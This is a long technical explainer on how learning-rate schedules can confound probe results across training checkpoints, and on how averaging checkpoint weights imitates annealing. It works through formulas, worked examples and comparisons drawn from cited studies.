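# Averaging checkpoint weights instead of annealing when probing a model across training

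## Why the learning rate can mislead a probe

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, over many thousands of small steps. Developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. To study how a network developed, researchers often train a probe on each checkpoint. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the network's internal activity. When a probe does well at one checkpoint and worse at a later one, it is natural to conclude that the network learned the property and then lost it.

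A difference in probe results between two checkpoints from one run may not be due to the amount of training. The checkpoints can also differ in learning rate, the setting that controls how far the weights move at each step. A high learning rate keeps the weights noisy, and the noise can affect the probe's results. Developers normally remove most of this noise at the end of training by annealing, which means lowering the learning rate towards zero, but intermediate checkpoints have not been annealed. Averaging the weights of several neighbouring checkpoints gives much of the benefit of annealing without further training, which is useful when there are many checkpoints to probe.

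### Probes and decodability

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model distinguishes *walk* from *walked*. She runs a few thousand sentences through the model and records the activations at each verb, which are the numbers one layer of the network produces there. Then she trains a classifier to predict the tense from those numbers, without changing the model's weights, and tests it on verbs she held out. Most such classifiers are linear, meaning they multiply each number by a coefficient and add up the results. A more powerful classifier might compute the tense itself, so its score would be weak evidence about the model.

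In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes of this kind on 25 language models to predict a word's inflection (*walked* is a past tense) and its lemma, or dictionary form (*walked* belongs to *walk*). Their linear probe is W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where the matrix X holds the activations, one row per word, the matrix Y holds the correct labels, I is the identity matrix, and the small constant λ discourages large coefficients. A property's decodability is how well a probe recovers it at a given layer and checkpoint.

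Even a linear probe can score well by memorising which words go with which labels. To control for this, Li and Subramani gave every word form a random label and trained an identical probe on those labels. They then subtracted its accuracy from the original probe's to get a measure called selectivity.

Following a property through training means repeating the whole procedure at every checkpoint. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for a model with 7 billion parameters (another word for weights) whose developers had released 360 checkpoints. They trained one classifier for each of the model's 32 layers at each checkpoint, which came to 11,520 classifiers for each of five datasets. The datasets covered properties such as whether a statement is true or toxic. Accuracy rose early in training and then fluctuated for the rest of it.

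High probe accuracy does not mean that the model uses the information, or even that training put it there. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations at one of nine sentences and trained a probe to find which one. After the model had trained on 8.4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. Before any training, when the model's weights were random, the same kind of probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the labels were shuffled.

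### Learning-rate schedules

Each training step computes the loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting text, on a small batch of examples. It also computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. The simplest method then subtracts the learning rate times the gradient from each weight. For example, a weight of 0.500 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.001 becomes 0.498.

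The learning rate usually rises from near zero during a short warmup and falls later in the run. There are two common ways to lower it.

On a cosine schedule, the learning rate starts to fall as soon as warmup ends. It follows half a cosine wave, falling slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again towards the planned end. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) used this schedule for a suite of more than 100 language models. Its 1-billion-parameter models warm up to a rate of 0.0002 over the first tenth of the run and finish at 0.00002. In a run of 160 billion tokens, warmup therefore takes 16 billion tokens, and by the usual formula the rate is 0.00011 at 88 billion tokens, halfway through the decay.

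The learning rate curve stretches with the planned length of the run, so after the same number of tokens the rate can be high in a long run and low in a short one. *ZEMA* (2026), a paper on a new training algorithm, describes runs planned for 3.2 billion tokens and cautions that the result at 0.4 billion is not what a fully annealed run of 0.4 billion would have given. Comparing two algorithms at the same point is still fair, because both follow the same schedule.

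A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the learning rate constant for most of the run, called the stable phase, and lowers it only near the end. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), the decay covers the last 20% of the tokens and ends at 0.00001. In a 100-billion-token run on this schedule, the checkpoints at 40 and 70 billion tokens have the same learning rate, but the finished model has a lower one. If a probe gives different results on the 70-billion-token checkpoint and the finished model, the cause could be the additional training or the lower learning rate, even without considering differences in the data.

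### Why the weights do not settle

The gradient from one batch is only an estimate of the gradient over all the training text. If a weight is already at its best value, the full gradient is zero, but one batch may still give a gradient of 1 and the next a gradient of −1. At a learning rate of 0.01, each of these moves the weight by 0.01, in opposite directions. Sometimes several steps in a row go the same way, until the weight is far enough from its best value that the full gradient brings it back. The weight therefore keeps moving within a band around its best value. Lowering the learning rate to 0.001 makes each step a tenth as large, which narrows the band. The excess loss from this movement is the noise floor, and it grows with the learning rate.

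Real networks show something like this at scale. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, measured how far the weights of one layer moved in OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model trained on two trillion tokens at a constant learning rate of 0.0003 after a 2,000-step warmup. With the type of optimiser Wilam assumes, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. If the steps were independent, 1,000 of them would move a weight about 0.0003 × √1000, or 0.0095. The weights moved between 0.51 and 0.67 of that distance. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, they moved 0.65 of the corresponding distance early in training and only 0.30 late in training. Successive steps therefore partly cancelled, increasingly so as training went on.

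Over most of this period the model was no longer improving at the simplest things it had learned. Wilam tracked the loss at places where Python's grammar largely determines the next token, such as the colon that ends the first line of a loop. From 84 billion tokens to the end of the constant-rate run, this loss was flat in 20 of 24 cases. The weights still kept moving, and the region they moved within shrank even though the learning rate was constant, so two checkpoints with the same learning rate may not be equally noisy.

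In the experiments in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), decaying the learning rate to zero gave a lower loss than stopping the decay at any of the higher rates tested. The paper's explanation is the one given above, that at a rate above zero the model keeps taking steps and cannot settle. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* adds that runs with larger learning rates and smaller batches generally gain more from annealing, as expected if annealing removes noise. These differences can change which learning rate looks best. The smallest rate in the grid always looked best before the decay, but the best rate afterwards was up to about four times larger.

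It is less certain that probe results get worse in the same way. Weights that are away from their best values produce slightly distorted activations, and each layer passes its distortions on to the next. Training a new probe at every checkpoint can compensate for part of this. For example, if the direction that separates past from present tense has only rotated, the new probe will find it, but it cannot recover a distinction that the distortion has blurred. In the same experiments on final learning rates, annealing changed the loss but had no consistent effect on two measures of the geometry of the network's representations. A noisier checkpoint with a higher loss may therefore still give a good reading for some properties.

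The direction of the error also depends on the schedule. If noise lowers decodability, a false fall requires the noise to increase, which could happen as the learning rate rises during warmup or when developers resume training at a higher rate after annealing. The usual decay at the end of a run could instead raise decodability without any new learning, or hide a genuine fall. Even at a constant rate, a researcher who probes only three or four checkpoints may see a fall by chance if a middle checkpoint happens to score well.

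### Intermediate checkpoints against completed runs

Qi and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a model partway through its learning-rate schedule and one that had finished. They took checkpoints at 20 and 40 billion tokens from a 160-billion-token run and compared them with separate models trained for exactly 20 and 40 billion tokens, each on a complete cosine schedule. They scored all four on six standard language tasks. After fine-tuning all four on 100,000 examples, they also tested them on the two easiest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The table gives percentages. "Single answer" means one deterministic attempt, and "any of 16" means that at least one of 16 sampled answers was right.

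| Model | Six language tasks | MATH level 1, single answer | MATH level 1, any of 16 | MATH level 2, single answer | MATH level 2, any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion, completed run | 46.43 | 2.75 | 17.85 | 3.36 | 15.10 |
| 20 billion, intermediate | 46.07 | 2.52 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 12.64 |
| 40 billion, completed run | 49.38 | 2.97 | 17.96 | 3.36 | 14.88 |
| 40 billion, intermediate | 49.06 | 1.37 | 9.38 | 2.68 | 8.72 |

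The intermediate checkpoints did worse than the completed runs in every column. On the language tasks the gap is only about a third of a percentage point, which could easily be chance. The gap is large on the mathematics problems with 16 attempts, where the intermediate checkpoint at 40 billion tokens solved little more than half as many as the completed run.

By the usual cosine formula, the long run's learning rate was still about 0.0002 at 20 billion tokens and 0.00019 at 40 billion, nine to ten times the rate at which the shorter runs ended. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap in results to the missing decay and data repetition together, and they did not run an experiment to separate the two. It is unclear how much data was repeated, since their settings list a single pass over the data and the corpus holds about 1.3 trillion tokens. Warmup also differed, taking up 16 of the first 20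 billion tokens in the long run and only 2 billion in the dedicated 20-billion-token run. The comparison supports their advice against using intermediate checkpoints as stand-ins for finished models, but it does not show how large the effect of the learning rate alone is.

It also contains a small example of a misleading trend. In the intermediate checkpoints, the success rate over 16 attempts drops between 20 and 40 billion tokens, from 11.44% to 9.38% on the easier problems and from 12.64% to 8.72% on the harder ones, but the completed runs show almost no change. The learning rate was nearly the same at both intermediate checkpoints, so it is unlikely to have caused the drop. Random variation between individual checkpoints, or in the fine-tuning that followed, seems more plausible. However, these scores measure problem solving, and a probe might not have shown the same drop.

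### Published falls in probe readings

Li and Subramani probed OLMo-2-7B between steps 5,000 and 734,000 of a 928,000-step run, and Pythia-6.9B between steps 1 and 111,000 of 143,000. In both models, the probe for a word's lemma was most accurate at early checkpoints and tended to get worse with further training. They plot this decline but don't list the accuracy at each checkpoint. In the released Pythia model, lemma accuracy was 0.980 at the first layer and 0.772 at the last. In the released OLMo model, it started at 0.832, peaked at 0.883 a quarter of the way up, and ended at 0.763. Accuracy for inflection stayed high in both models throughout.

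Lemma accuracy fell while selectivity rose, which can only happen if the probe with random labels lost more accuracy than the real one. For example, if the real probe fell from 0.90 to 0.80 and the random-label probe from 0.85 to 0.65 (invented numbers), selectivity would rise from 0.05 to 0.15. Attaching an arbitrary label to each word form had become harder at the later checkpoints, and the lemma probe may have been relying on the same word-by-word differences. Li and Subramani take this to mean that the models move away from surface word identity and suppress irrelevant correlations over training. They also acknowledge that lemma prediction is a harder task than inflection, with far more possible answers.

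Their study does not separate the effects of learning from those of the learning rate schedule, and it does not report either model's learning rate. If the rate was falling over most of the steps they probed, as it would on a cosine schedule, the noise was probably shrinking while accuracy fell, so noise would be a poor explanation for the drop. This reasoning does not cover the earliest checkpoints, because Pythia's first reading comes after a single step, and a comparison that starts during warmup includes a period when the rate is rising. Both series stop a little under 80% of the way through training, so neither shows how the last part affected the probe.

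The schedule is better documented for the fall in OpenCoder-1.5B. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, trained linear probes to recognise whether a piece of Python was used in its grammatical role, for instance whether *for* opened a loop or appeared in a comment. Accuracy could not be used to track change, because the median across 164 such constructs was 0.998 or 0.999 at every trained checkpoint. Wilam therefore also reported the margin, the distance of a test example from the probe's decision boundary, counted as negative when the example falls on the wrong side. The median margin was 3.2 before training, 13.8 at 4.19 billion tokens, 16.5 at 83.9 billion and 14.8 at 2,034 billion. The margin fell for 149 of the 164 constructs between the last two of these checkpoints.

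The peak and the final reading share the same learning rate of 0.0003, so a change in the rate cannot account for the fall. It may have contributed to the rise, because the first reading comes at step 1,000, halfway through the 2,000-step warmup, before the rate had reached its full value. Noise at a constant rate could still explain the fall. The count of 149 out of 164 constructs is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the constructs share the same two sets of weights and one unusual checkpoint could shift most of them together. Readings at neighbouring checkpoints would help test this, but Wilam ran the probe at only three points after training began.

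Wilam uses the margin mainly to argue that probes are a poor way to follow a construct through training, and does not claim that the model forgot anything. The paper also notes that the margin starts to fall at the same point where the neurons' response to these constructs starts to shrink. Other measurements on the same model make forgetting look unlikely. For 16 constructs, Wilam switched off the neurons that respond most strongly and compared the damage with that from switching off a random set. The median extra loss was 0.25 nats (the unit of the loss) at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end of training, so the model depended on those neurons more at the end, when the probe's margin was smaller.

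OpenCoder also has an annealing branch, which starts from the main run at 1.57 trillion tokens and lowers the learning rate over the next 100 billion. On that branch, the set of neurons carrying each construct changed more slowly for all 169 constructs that Wilam followed. However, the mix of training data changed at the same time as the learning rate, so their effects cannot be separated.

Both falls may be real changes in how the models represent their input, but a single series of raw checkpoints is not enough to tell such changes from artefacts. Researchers can make the checkpoints more comparable in three ways. A cooldown branch is a short extra run that starts from an intermediate checkpoint and anneals it, which gives a settled network to probe but requires additional training for each checkpoint. Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints takes almost no compute, and *When,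 Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) reports that averaged checkpoints closely track a run with a faster decay, although replacing annealing entirely with averaging gave worse final results. Averaging the probe scores of neighbouring checkpoints is simpler still and evens out the scatter between them, but it leaves each network as noisy as before.

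## How an average of checkpoints imitates a falling learning rate

An average of checkpoints equals the oldest checkpoint plus a fraction of each update made after it, with smaller fractions for later updates. This is close to what training with a falling learning rate would have produced.

Averaging is much older than this explanation. *ScheduleFree+* (2026), a paper on training language models without a learning-rate schedule, traces it to work by David Ruppert in 1988 and Boris Polyak in 1990 on convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a single bowl. In a bowl, the loss at the average of several points is never higher than the average of their losses. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks, because two good networks can have a bad one halfway between them. The paper remarks that weight averaging "obviously shouldn't work".

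*Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate* (Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues, 2023) showed that several common averages correspond to particular learning-rate schedules. *WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) then showed how to build an average that imitates a chosen schedule.

### Rewriting the average in terms of updates

Suppose a run saved the checkpoints θ₀, θ₁, …, θₖ, where each θ is the full list of the network's weights. Let gᵢ be the total update between θᵢ₋₁ and θᵢ, so that θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − gᵢ. If the developers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, gᵢ is the sum of 1,000 steps, with the learning rate already included. Each checkpoint is then the starting point minus all the updates so far:

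θⱼ = θ₀ − (g₁ + g₂ + … + gⱼ)

Now take a weighted average in which checkpoint θⱼ has the share cⱼ. The shares are not negative and add up to 1. Every checkpoint contains θ₀, so the average contains all of it. The update gᵢ is only in the checkpoints saved after it, from θᵢ to θₖ, so its factor in the average is the sum of their shares. Grouping the terms by update instead of by checkpoint, which amounts to swapping the order of two sums, gives:

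average = θ₀ − (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₖgₖ), where wᵢ = cᵢ + cᵢ₊₁ + … + cₖ

When five checkpoints are averaged equally, four contain the first update, three contain the second, two contain the third and only the newest contains the fourth. The average is therefore θ₀ − (4/5 g₁ + 3/5 g₂ + 2/5 g₃ + 1/5 g₄), where θ₀ is the oldest checkpoint and each g is the update subtracted in one interval. The newest checkpoint contains all four updates in full. Averaging has the same effect on these recorded updates as cutting the learning rate to 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of its value in the four intervals, which is a linear decay.

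For example, suppose one weight has the values 0.500, 0.460, 0.490, 0.450 and 0.480 at the five checkpoints. Their mean is 0.476. The four updates are 0.04, −0.03, 0.04 and −0.03, and 0.500 − (0.8 × 0.04 − 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.03) is also 0.476.

This follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any optimiser and any loss. The imitated schedule falls in steps because every update between two consecutive checkpoints gets the same factor. More closely spaced checkpoints make the schedule smoother.

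### Choosing a decay curve

Tian and colleagues' theorem runs the calculation backwards. Given the factors w₁ to wₖ that a decay curve would put on the updates, exactly one set of shares produces them:

- cₖ = wₖ for the newest checkpoint
- cⱼ = wⱼ − wⱼ₊₁ for each checkpoint in between
- c₀ = 1 − w₁ for the oldest

For the checkpoints in between, wⱼ and wⱼ₊₁ are sums of the same shares, except that only wⱼ includes cⱼ, so wⱼ − wⱼ₊₁ = cⱼ. A checkpoint's share is therefore the amount by which the imitated learning rate drops at that point. The factors must start at 1 or below, never increase and never become negative. An ordinary average cannot imitate a rising learning rate, because that would need a negative share.

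Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *QAM*, use three decay curves, written here as functions of s, the fraction of the decay that has passed. For five checkpoints, s takes the values 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5, and the theorem gives these shares:

| Decay curve | Factors on the four updates | Shares of the five checkpoints, oldest first |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1 − s | 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 |
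| Cosine, cos(πs/2) | 0.95, 0.81, 0.59, 0.31 | 0.05, 0.14, 0.22, 0.28, 0.31 |
| One minus square root, 1 − √s | 0.55, 0.37, 0.23, 0.11 | 0.45, 0.19, 0.14, 0.12, 0.11 |

The square-root curve drops sharply at the start, so the oldest checkpoint gets almost half of the total weight in the average. The cosine curve falls slowly at first and gives more weight to the newest checkpoints.

An exponential moving average fits the same scheme. After every step it keeps a fraction β of the old average and adds a fraction 1 − β of the current weights. The latest update has only entered once, so its factor is 1 − β, and the update m steps from the end has the factor 1 − βᵐ. With β = 0.99, the last update counts for 1%, the one 100 steps from the end for 63%, and the one 300 steps from the end for 95%. An EMA thus imitates a learning rate that stays near its full value for most of the run and falls faster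 and faster over the last few hundred steps. (Tian and colleagues call this curve convex and the square-root curve concave, the reverse of the usual mathematical terms.)

Sandler and colleagues derived the same curve for an EMA and the linear one for an equal average. They showed that the midpoint between two checkpoints corresponds to halving the learning rate over the whole stretch between them. To test this, they trained an image classifier at one learning rate and started side runs from points along the way, using the schedules from their formulas. The side runs closely matched the averages in accuracy.

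### Steep and flat directions

The algebra explains what averaging does to the updates but not why the result should be a better network. For that, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, use a model with a single weight x and the loss L(x) = ½dx². The best value is x = 0, and the curvature d sets how steeply the loss rises on either side. Each measured gradient is the true one, dx, plus random noise ξ with variance σ². At a constant learning rate η, one step is

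xₜ₊₁ = b·xₜ − ηξₜ, where b = 1 − ηd

Each step moves the weight towards zero by the factor b and adds new noise. As long as ηd is between 0 and 2, the two effects eventually balance. The variance v of the weight then stays the same from one step to the next, so v = b²v + η²σ², which gives

v = ησ² / (d(2 − ηd))

The average excess loss in one direction is ½dv, or ησ² / (2(2 − ηd)). When ηd is small, this noise floor is about ησ²/4, so it is roughly proportional to the learning rate and barely depends on the curvature. The weight varies more in a flat direction, but a deviation of a given size raises the loss less, so steep and flat directions add about the same amount to the loss once they have reached this balance.

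In *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same cancellation for an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient, a simplified version of Adam, which is widely used to train language models. They then trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) for 10,000 steps, lowering the learning rate from 0.0006 to various final values over the last 1,000. Except at low final rates, the loss was close to 3.145 plus 110 times the final rate. By this formula, finishing at 0.0006 instead of near zero would raise the loss by about 0.066. But the loss was lowest at a final rate of about 0.00005 and rose below that, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the rate falling too fast for the weights to settle.

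An EMA leaves the training run alone and smooths its path. Call the averaged weight y. Because yₜ = βyₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)xₜ, the covariance c between y and x must satisfy c = βbc + (1 − β)v, so c = (1 − β)v / (1 − βb). The variance of y satisfies Var(y) = β²Var(y) + (1 − β)²v + 2β(1 − β)bc. Substituting c and solving gives the fraction of the variance that remains after averaging:

Var(y) / Var(x) = (1 − β)(1 + βb) / ((1 + β)(1 − βb))

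With β = 0.99, averaging removes about 91% of the variance in the steeper direction, where ηd is 0.1, but only about 9% in the flatter one, where ηd is 0.001.

The effect of averaging depends on how quickly displacements decay in each direction. After m steps, a fraction bᵐ of a displacement remains, so the decay takes roughly 1/(ηd) steps. At ηd = 0.1, that is 10 steps. An EMA with β = 0.99 covers about 100 steps, which is enough for the weight to move to both sides of its best value many times, so the deviations largely cancel. At ηd = 0.001, the decay takes about 1,000 steps, so the weight stays mostly on one side over those 100 steps and little cancels. When both ηd and 1 − β are small, the fraction of the variance left after averaging is close to (1 − β) / (1 − β + ηd).

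Researchers who use public checkpoints usually have a few widely spaced copies and no EMA over every step. Sandler and colleagues also give a formula for this case. For K equally weighted checkpoints that are Δ steps apart, the remaining fraction is

1/K + (2/K) × [(1 − 1/K)r + (1 − 2/K)r² + … + (1/K)rᴷ⁻¹], where r = b^Δ

The next table applies both formulas to directions of different steepness. The last column is for five checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart.

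| ηd | Memory in steps | EMA, β = 0.99 | EMA, β = 0.999 | Five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

In this model, averaging five checkpoints cannot bring the variance below about a fifth of a single checkpoint's, even where their noise is independent. But because the checkpoints cover a long stretch of training, averaging them reduces noise in flatter directions that a short EMA barely affects. Neither method reduces the noise much in the flattest directions.

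Sandler and colleagues also give a geometric picture for two checkpoints far enough apart to be independent. At a constant learning rate, the weights end up moving roughly on the surface of a sphere whose radius grows with the square root of the rate. The midpoint between two independent points on that surface is about 1/√2 of the radius from the center, the same distance as the weights would be at half the learning rate.

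### The river valley

Averaging spares the flat directions, which is useful because most of the lasting progress may happen there. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the loss to a valley with steep sides and a river running gently downhill along the bottom. Its simplest example has two weights, x and y, and the loss is ½γx² − y. Noise makes x bounce between the hillsides, while y moves steadily downstream and lowers the loss. A higher learning rate increases both the bouncing and the speed downstream.

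Wen and colleagues split the loss into a river part, which depends on how far downstream the weights are, and a hill part, which depends on their height above the river. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions including a straight river, the hill part is approximately proportional to the learning rate, and progress downstream is proportional to the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Annealing therefore brings the weights down to the river and reveals progress that the bouncing had hidden. Averaging should do much the same, since the average of points on opposite hillsides lies near the bottom, though somewhat upstream of the newest checkpoint.

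To look for this shape in a real network, they trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters at a constant learning rate and took the checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens. Along the straight line between the two sets of weights, the loss fell and then rose, so mixtures of the two were better than either. They also started a second run from the 20-billion-token checkpoint and annealed it over the next 5 billion tokens. Along the line between that run's starting and final weights, the loss fell steadily. Both results match what the valley picture predicts. They also show that non-convexity didn't prevent averaging from helping for these two checkpoints, although a straight line between two points covers very little of a space with 124 million dimensions.

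Wen and colleagues suggest that the valley comes from differences in how predictable text is. They show this with an invented language in which each sentence names a city and then one of its residents. At the best solution, the total curvature for a city is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of its residents' names. If everyone in a city is called Ken, the curvature is 0, and if two names are equally common, it is 0.5. The flat river therefore corresponds to certain facts and the steep hillsides to uncertain predictions.

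If real language works the same way, the noise at a high learning rate would mostly affect how a model divides probability among several plausible continuations. A probe for something the text nearly always determines might give similar results on raw and averaged checkpoints. This is only a prediction, because Wen and colleagues did not train any probes.

### Where the imitation fails

Averaging five equally weighted checkpoints imitates a linear learning-rate decay that begins at the oldest checkpoint and ends at the newest, using only data the model has already trained on. This differs from a cooldown branch, which starts from the newest checkpoint and trains on more data.

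Even a decay over the same stretch of training would not end at exactly the same point as the average. A lower learning rate would have led the weights along a different path, with different gradients, while an average can only rescale the updates from the original run.

Wang and colleagues' analysis of losses like ½dx² makes the gap between averaging and actually lowering the learning rate easy to calculate when there is no noise. Suppose each interval at the full learning rate halves the distance to the best value. Starting from a distance of 1, the five checkpoints are at 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, and their average is 0.3875. A run that lowered its rate to 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% in successive intervals would multiply the distance by 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and end at 0.3024. The newest raw checkpoint is closer than either, because without noise, lowering the rate only slows progress.

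If each interval shortens the distance to the best value by only 1%, the average ends at 0.98020 and the real decay at 0.98014. The average imitates decay very accurately when the weights move slowly, but poorly when they cover much of the distance to their best value within the window. An average that includes checkpoints from a period of rapid learning is therefore a bad substitute for annealing.

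Wang and colleagues also found shares that remove this error. For the linear decay over five checkpoints, they are about 0.04, 0.25, 0.43, 0.25 and 0.04. On any quadratic loss without noise, this average ends exactly where the real decay would. However, it relies mostly on the three middle checkpoints, so it cancels less noise than an equal average. If the checkpoints have independent noise, the variance of an average is proportional to the sum of its squared shares, so the corrected average keeps 31% of a single checkpoint's variance and the equal one keeps 20%. The equal average may therefore be better when the main aim is to remove noise.

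No method of combining checkpoints can be exact for all other losses. Wang and colleagues constructed two loss functions for which gradient descent produces identical checkpoints, with identical gradients and loss values at each one, but a decaying run from the same start ends in a different place on each. A method that uses only the checkpoints must give the same answer for both, so it must be wrong for at least one. The unavoidable error shrinks with the cube of the step size, so halving the step size makes it about eight times smaller. This result applies to plain gradient descent without noise and does not show how large the error is for a language model.

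Sandler and colleagues tracked the gradient of one fixed batch of images over 1,000 steps of training their classifier. The gradient's length changed by less than 5%, and its direction generally stayed within 60 degrees of where it started. Reusing old updates is therefore reasonable over 1,000 steps, but a language model's checkpoints can be much further apart.

In the same work, the midpoint of two checkpoints and a real run at half the learning rate had nearly the same loss but different weights. Tian and colleagues likewise found that annealing made language models' weight matrices more sensitive to small changes in their input and concentrated their effect in fewer directions, while merging largely avoided both changes. An averaged checkpoint can thus perform as well as an annealed one but differ in internal structure, and this difference matters more for probing than for most other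 uses.

### A bias that averaging keeps

In the quadratic model, the weight spends equal time on both sides of its best value, so a long enough average settles at that value. Real losses can be steeper on one side of the minimum than on the other. Hu and colleagues show the effect of this asymmetry with the loss f(x) = ½x² + a(sin x − x), where a is between 0 and 1. Its minimum is still at x = 0, but its curvature is 1 − a sin x, so near the minimum it is flatter on the right than on the left, and noise carries the weight further to the right.

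Once the weight has settled into a steady pattern, the average gradient must be zero, because otherwise the average position would keep moving. The gradient is x + a(cos x − 1), so the average position is a times the average of (1 − cos x), which is above zero whenever the weight fluctuates. An EMA reduces the fluctuations around that position but does not bring the position back to zero. Lowering the learning rate does, because it shrinks the fluctuations that cause the offset.

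In this example the offset is small. If a is 0.5 and the weight typically fluctuates by 0.2, the average position is about 0.01. The excess loss there is about 0.00005, compared with about 0.02 for the fluctuating weight, so averaging removes nearly all of the excess. The offset is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so two averaged checkpoints from the stable phase should have similar offsets if the loss has a similar shape around both. Comparing them with each other is therefore safer than comparing either with an annealed model.

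Hu and colleagues' experiments suggest that combining averaging and annealing can work better than using either alone. They trained an image generator with 675 million parameters and evaluated it at 400,000 steps. With a constant learning rate and an EMA, its loss was 0.43738. Annealing over the last 40,000 steps gave 0.43696 without an EMA and 0.43691 with one. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the EMA alone scored 9.21, annealing alone 9.49 and both together 9.12. Annealing alone therefore gave a slightly lower loss than the EMA alone, but worse image quality. The remaining bias could explain part of the gap in the loss, but the experiment did not isolate its effect.

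Tian and colleagues found no such benefit from combining the two in a language model with 16.3 billion parameters. Merging checkpoints from within a decay did not improve on the decay, and annealing a merged checkpoint gave no better result than annealing a raw one. They conclude that merging and annealing are alternative ways to get much the same result.

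## How much of the benefit of annealing is recovered

To measure how much of the benefit averaging recovers, a researcher compares the raw checkpoint, the averaged checkpoint and an annealed model after the same amount of training. Suppose their losses are 3.00, 2.96 and 2.95. Annealing lowers the loss by 0.05 and averaging lowers it by 0.04, so averaging recovers 80% of the benefit.

Few papers report results for the raw checkpoint, the averaged checkpoint and the annealed model together. Many compare the average only with the raw checkpoint, which shows that averaging helps but not how close it comes to annealing. Others compare it only with the annealed model, so a gap of 0.01 could be a tenth of the benefit of annealing or half of it.

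Averaging weights over a short stretch of training has usually come close to matching real annealing, and has sometimes beaten it. It has worked less well as a replacement for a long decay. All of these results are for loss, benchmark scores or image quality, not probes.

### Faster training, but no full replacement

In 2023, Sunny Sanyal and colleagues showed that averaging recent checkpoints speeds up language-model training and helps more at higher learning rates. In 2024, Alexander Hägele and colleagues compared averaging with annealing. *Anytime Pretraining* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in this comparison, averaging over a fixed-length window improved the models throughout training but did not fully close the gap to annealing.

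*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* tested averaging on seven tasks from AlgoPerf, a benchmark suite for training algorithms. The tasks include ad-click prediction, medical scan reconstruction, translation and speech recognition. Each has a target score, which the suite's developers set by heavily tuning four optimisers. With the usual cosine schedule, averaging let the models reach their targets in 78% of the steps on average. Training on the whole collection took an estimated 636 GPU-hours without averaging, 548 with a window average and 540 with an EMA.

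Averaging saves training time when the run is stopped early. Averaged weights from partway through a cosine schedule behave like the final weights of a shorter run that has already annealed, so they reach a given score sooner than the raw weights. By the end of the full schedule, the raw weights have annealed too, and averaging adds little. For a speech recogniser, the study compared a constant learning rate with rates that fell to half their peak and to zero. Averaging improved the final score substantially when there was little or no annealing, but made almost no difference after annealing to zero.

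The study then dropped the schedule and used averaging alone. This gave a worse final score than annealing on six of the seven tasks. The exception was scan reconstruction, where results varied widely between runs. On two tasks, including click prediction, the averaged weights still reached the target, though later than the annealed runs. The paper shows these results as a plot, so the size of the shortfall is hard to state.

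### Small language models against tuned cosine runs

Meterez and colleagues tested averaging against a strong baseline. They trained language models with 150 million and 300 million parameters on web text. For the smaller model they chose six training lengths, doubling from 3.3 billion to about 106 billion tokens. At each length they trained several cosine runs with different optimiser settings and kept the best. They compared these with an EMA of the weights from a single long run at a constant learning rate, evaluated at the same six points. The EMA's half-life was 4% of the training so far, so the average covered more tokens as the run went on.

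To check that this works without hindsight, they picked the constant-rate settings that looked best at about 13 billion tokens and kept them for the rest of the run. From there to 106 billion tokens, the smaller averaged model's loss was never more than 0.0051 above that of the best cosine run. For the larger model, settings picked the same way at 26 billion tokens beat the best cosine run at every length tested from there to 106 billion.

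The models were small and trained without weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Meterez and colleagues caution that weight decay, other optimisers or much larger models could change how the schedules compare.

### Large models against real decays

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, studied checkpoint averaging at ByteDance on models with up to 200 billion parameters. They conclude that merging checkpoints from the stable phase can predict a model's performance after annealing, which would let developers judge a run without annealing the model.

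Li and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from a model with 13 billion parameters that uses 1.3 billion of them for each token. They trained two branches from a checkpoint at 1.4 trillion tokens, one at a constant learning rate and one with annealing, for 250 billion tokens each. They then averaged checkpoints from the constant-rate branch. The averages scored well above both branches at first, and later were comparable to the annealed branch.

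The early lead is less impressive than it sounds, because near the start of its branch the annealed model had barely lowered its learning rate, while the average already imitated a completed decay. The fair comparison is at the end of the branch, where Li and colleagues show two similar curves and call the results comparable. This supports using averages to forecast annealed performance, at least for one model and one decay length, but it doesn't show how large the forecast errors typically are.

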